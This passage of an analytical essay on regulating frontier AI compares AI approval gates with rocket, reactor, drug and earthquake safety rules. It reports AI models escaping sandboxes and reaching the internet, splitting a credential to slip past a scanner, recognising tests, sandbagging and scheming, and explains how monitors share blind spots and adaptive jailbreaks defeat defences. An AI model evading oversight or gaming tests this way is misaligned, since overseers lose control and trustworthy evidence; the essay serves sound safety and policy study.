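The FRONTIER Act, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would also have the government license independent organisations to assess companies. Anthropic's draft would allow companies to pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

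Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft bill would let the government act only on risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws. The firm notes that no incident disclosed by then had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

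The larger problem with the draft is that the government would have to forecast severity, which nobody can do reliably for these systems. In early July 2026, officials could have observed that OpenAI's agents had found ways to reach the internet and were sharing them, but they could hardly have convinced a judge that $1 billion in damage was imminent. Like Thiokol's engineers, they would have had to prove that it was unsafe to go on. A high standard of proof protects companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but officials could meet it more easily if the law specified an observable sign, such as an escape from isolation.

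Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) comes closer to this. It proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Under the fifth principle, the government could block training or deployment if capabilities passed set limits and safeguards had not kept up. Officials could apply that rule without a damage estimate, although someone would still have to choose the limits.

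The speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. A waiting period helps only if a warning can appear before it ends. The UK AI Security Institute reported Astra's unrequested attacks 25 days after that model's release, which would have been too late for a 14-day wait starting at release but within a 60-day one.

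Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they follow the new rules. Liability is a useful addition when a company can pay for the harm, but it is a weaker deterrent against a disaster so large that the company would go bankrupt before compensating the victims.

Critics disagree about what is missing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation can't work because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They think companies could continue dangerous work with official approval.

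Their objection is strong against any gate that treats a passed test as proof of safety. It is weaker against a gate that keeps a model isolated until its developer has shown that specific safeguards work, because showing this requires less knowledge of the future. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prefer a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would allow no waivers, but officials would still need a test to determine whether a system matches or exceeds human abilities.

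Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the October draft, which is much weaker than what the essay proposes. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it publicly.

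## Where do the engineering comparisons fail for AI?

Some of the assumptions behind engineering rules fail for AI models. Launch teams can assume that measuring a thundercloud doesn't change how it behaves, and reactor operators can assume that nobody will redesign the reactor while it is starting up. The differences between AI models and these systems are serious, though engineers have encountered versions of most of them before.

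### Models that recognise tests

A behaviour test is useful for a gate only if a model acts much the same in the test as in real use. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's wishes. The rate at which a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

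*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and adds a new measurement. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

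A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act on it. But suppose a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, which it does in 90% of actual tests. If its ratings of tests and of real use follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model that scores 76% at telling tests from real use would also behave well in about 61% of real use, because it would often mistake real use for a test. A model that scores 89% would behave well in only about 33% of real use. Both would misbehave in 10% of tests, so a gate that relied on those tests could not distinguish them.

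Models often mistake real use for a test. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, six models did so about half the time. The team treats these scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

The evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) examines models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of tasks that needed a single reply and 6% of tasks where they acted step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, behaved unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the runs where it did not. If suspicion caused the difference, a test that made the model suspicious in 80% of runs would show unsafe behaviour in 27% of all runs, well below the 39% expected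 in real use.

An obviously dangerous task could make a model both suspect a test and act cautiously, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then guessed that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

These rates count only the suspicions that a model writes down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies models that exploit flaws in a task instead of solving it, found such remarks extremely rare but treats the rate as a lower bound. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that the rates in companies' system cards may also be unreliable. It uses a model that leaves a marker in its output when it recognises a test but seldom mentions the test, so researchers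 can study cases they would miss if they only read its reasoning.

Models can also distort tests of capability. They may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or recognize that a task is a test and use that knowledge to find the answers. Sandbagging is more dangerous for a gate because it makes a model look too weak to need safeguards. OpenAI made sandbagging a research category in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, outside the tracked categories that have High and Critical thresholds.

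Engineers have dealt with this problem in cars. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process. Drug trials handle a milder version of the problem by not telling patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo.

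AI developers can likewise test models on real work. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having another model write a new one. This is closer to real use than an invented scenario, but Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected the ratings after they replaced the last nine messages. Other researchers altered the internal activity linked to test recognition and saw safety-related behaviour change. A developer could use this method to suppress a model's recognition of a test while testing it, but outsiders would need access to the model's internals.

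### No law links small failures to large ones

AI developers have no equivalent of the Gutenberg-Richter law for incidents. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

A decline in minor failures can even give false reassurance. Injury rates at BP's American refineries were improving before an explosion at the one in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel concluded that the company had wrongly treated those rates as evidence that its plants were safe from such disasters. Falls and explosions have different causes, so preventing falls did little to prevent explosions. A developer could make the same mistake by treating a drop in rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that a model would stay in its sandbox.

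Drug developers also work without a complete theory. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Trials make up for this by measuring the outcome directly in many people. AI developers can also measure frequent failures directly. OpenAI built new tests from its long-running model's misbehaviour and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in actual use.

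This answers the objection for common failures, but not for failures too rare to appear in a trial. Lithium is also the same substance in every batch, whereas a developer's next model may differ from the one it tested.

### Harm before the gate

A launch gate works well partly because the launch team can keep the public away from a rocket on its pad. An AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. According to ITHome, the company also concluded from the breach that it can't rely on sandboxes alone. Yet the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

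Reactor start-up and drug trials are better comparisons for AI than a launch, because their staff treat the test itself as dangerous. A developer can do the same by placing gates before extending a training run, connecting a model to tools or switching off safeguards for an evaluation.

OpenAI's September guidelines include a step of this kind. As The Indian Express reports, staff would use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, then close the gaps they find. They would do a safety analysis first because the attack is risky. The later model will probably be more capable than the checkpoint, so it may escape a sandbox that held the checkpoint. Reactor operators also must choose how far to go before the next measurement, but they can extrapolate from earlier measurements to predict the critical point. Nobody has a similar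 way to predict when a model will be able to escape.

### Systems that keep changing

A rocket launches once, but a developer or its customers can change an AI system at any time by adding a tool, granting a permission or fine-tuning the model. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations, so testing every version is impractical.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that an approval state which changes it covers. In their example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and the software around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. A new jailbreak or a significant enhancement after release could also trigger an update to the safety case.

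Under a similar rule, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers at least every six months whether the report needs an update.

Customers can make some of the riskiest changes to an AI system themselves. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system could greatly increase the possible harm without telling the developer. Aviation handles this problem well by requiring approval for significant modifications as well as for the original aircraft. Similarly, an AI developer could let agents reach payment systems only through connections it has reviewed.

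### Releases that nobody can reverse

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, because anyone may have copied them. People who have the weights can also train the model to ignore its safeguards. If staff discover a dangerous fault 30 days after release, they can limit exposure to those 30 days by shutting down a hosted model, but a published model stays available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

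Publishing a model's weights needs a separate gate, and the developer should test the model as if attackers had already removed its safeguards. The developer could also host the model first and publish the weights only after a period of use without serious problems. That would reveal faults that ordinary users trigger, but not those that appear only after someone retrains the model. Withholding the weights also has a drawback, since outside researchers can't inspect the internal activity of a closed model.

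A model's output can also outlast the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for example, produced one of the contest entries that built on the long-running OpenAI model's unauthorised post. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now wants developers to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects. Such tracing is similar to a manufacturer tracing a faulty part, but it works only where the developer controls the records.

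### Attackers adapt

Unlike the storm clouds that launch rules guard against, criminals search for gaps in a model's safeguards. A measured failure rate can therefore be misleading. A safeguard might fail on one random request in 10,000, but an attacker who finds the right wording could succeed almost every time and share that wording with others.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had almost never succeeded. Good results against old attacks are therefore poor evidence that a safeguard will withstand new ones.

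Security engineers have long experience with adversaries. They pay outsiders to try to break their safeguards, limit what a successful attacker can reach, and assume that attackers know how the safeguards work. AI developers can do the same. But security engineers also expect to fix some weaknesses only after an attack has succeeded. That is reasonable when the loss is a stolen password, but much less reasonable when the first successful attack could help someone make a biological weapon.

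The model itself may act as an adversary. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends storing records of its agents' activity in a form that can't be overwritten, so that agents can't hide what they have done.

### Safeguards that fail together

A backup is most useful when it doesn't fail at the same time as the safeguard it supports. In the later stages of OpenAI's monitoring, reviewer models examine a model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitors resemble the model they watch, they may share its blind spots.

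Nuclear engineers allow for shared failures with a beta factor, the share of one component's failures that would also affect its backups. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of violations:

| Number of monitors | Missed by all if independent | Missed by all if 10% of misses are shared | Missed by all if 50% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 2.56% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.50% |

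With a beta factor of 10%, no number of monitors can reduce the misses below 0.5%. A third monitor of the same kind adds very little, so developers would do better to look for a different kind.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These results don't give a beta factor for monitors, because the study measured wrong answers to questions rather than missed attacks. Staff could measure that factor by planting violations and recording which ones each monitor misses.

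Reactor designers reduce shared failures by using safeguards that work on different physical principles. OpenAI partly follows this approach by combining internal detectors with models that read reasoning. Cutting the network connection is a more distinct safeguard because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement. Human reviewers also differ from models, but they may be unable to follow what a very capable model is doing. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, think people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what they can understand.

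### The debate over safety cases

A safety case could bring these partial answers together. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope, the objective the system must meet, the argument that it does so, and the supporting evidence. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument. Writing out the argument helps people find gaps and see which conclusions to doubt if a safeguard fails. Safety cases are also more flexible than fixed rules because developers can choose methods that suit a particular model.

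The same paper reports little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics warn that they can create false confidence. A typical objective might be to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million a year. Nobody can show that a frontier model meets it, so early safety cases would probably use substitutes such as capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, but advise decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods improve.

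"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" predicted that the easiest safety argument, that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, would stop working as models improved. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so the argument can't be used for that model in that area. A developer must then argue that its controls can contain the model, that the model is trustworthy, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. Sandbox escapes weaken the first argument, models' ability to recognize tests weakens the second, and errors shared between AI systems weaken the third.

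Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but neglected much of the established practice. Advocates point to the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced them in 1965. That history does little to justify AI developers' safety cases if the developers don't adopt those industries' methods.

In their view, the main omission is work before deployment. Engineers normally begin a safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system, but many AI proposals concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the evidence. A safety case for an AI model would also have to justify earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training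 data and whether to use a design that performs better but hides its reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that links a claim directly to test results without explaining why the results support it. A safety case written this way can become "paper safety", a formality used to approve whatever the company has already decided to do.

The criticism by Feakins and colleagues fits much of the work they review, but it is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document that developers should begin before deployment. OpenAI's September guidelines have also moved in the direction Feakins and colleagues recommend, by applying safety cases to training.

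Starting earlier does not solve the problem of weak evidence. Feakins and colleagues' example of reducing risk is a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1% in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, and they suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But the researchers who tested the method could not rule out that models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. The rate of scheming in real use could therefore be higher than 1%.

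Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity in a risk assessment appear infinite. They turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't solve the problem, because if severity is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in risk. The principle is more useful for judging which safeguards are practicable. If several developers already train models without live internet access, another developer would need a good reason not to do the same.

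Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to adding up the risks of separate components. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents in complex systems can happen even when every component works as designed. For example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early, a failure that did not require any part to break.

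OpenAI's long-running model caused a similar failure. It split a login credential into two pieces and reassembled them later to get past a scanner that looked for credentials. The scanner could have caught every whole credential and still missed this one, so its measured failure rate would not have indicated the danger.

Leveson instead proposes specifying limits that the whole system must respect, then working out how the controls could fail to enforce them. This suits a condition-based gate because it doesn't require a probability for every possible accident. Developers would still need measured failure rates to decide whether a monitor is good enough.

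A safety case can also state its own doubts. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes how a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by models against their developers:

- Training did not encourage it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
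- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

These claims are connected. If a model can plan subversion without detectable reasoning, seeing no attempts in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence of safety. A good safety case would state that connection. Doubts about the claims also have to affect the decision, so the gate should stay closed if nobody can assess a necessary claim.

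### Which engineering methods carry over?

In the table below, "good" means that a method already handles a similar problem, "partial" that it handles a milder version, and "poor" that it offers little help. None of the four methods was designed for intelligent adversaries, so developers have to borrow defenses against them from security engineering. Drug dosing is rated only "partial" for coping with a lack of theory, because the TGN1412 trial showed how badly a first dose can go wrong when researchers misunderstand a drug's mechanism.

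| Difference | Launch rules | Reactor start-up | Drug dosing | Earthquake traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system may recognise a test | Poor | Poor | Partial | Poor |
| No law links small failures to large ones | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor |
| Harm can occur before release | Poor | Good | Good | Partial |
| The system keeps changing | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Nobody can reverse a release | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial |
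| Attackers adapt | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Safeguards may fail together | Partial | Good | Poor | Poor |
| **Feature that survives** | Missing evidence counts against launching | Predict the result of each step, and stop if it is wrong | Expose one person first, then wait | Stop well below the harmful level, and restart only with new evidence |
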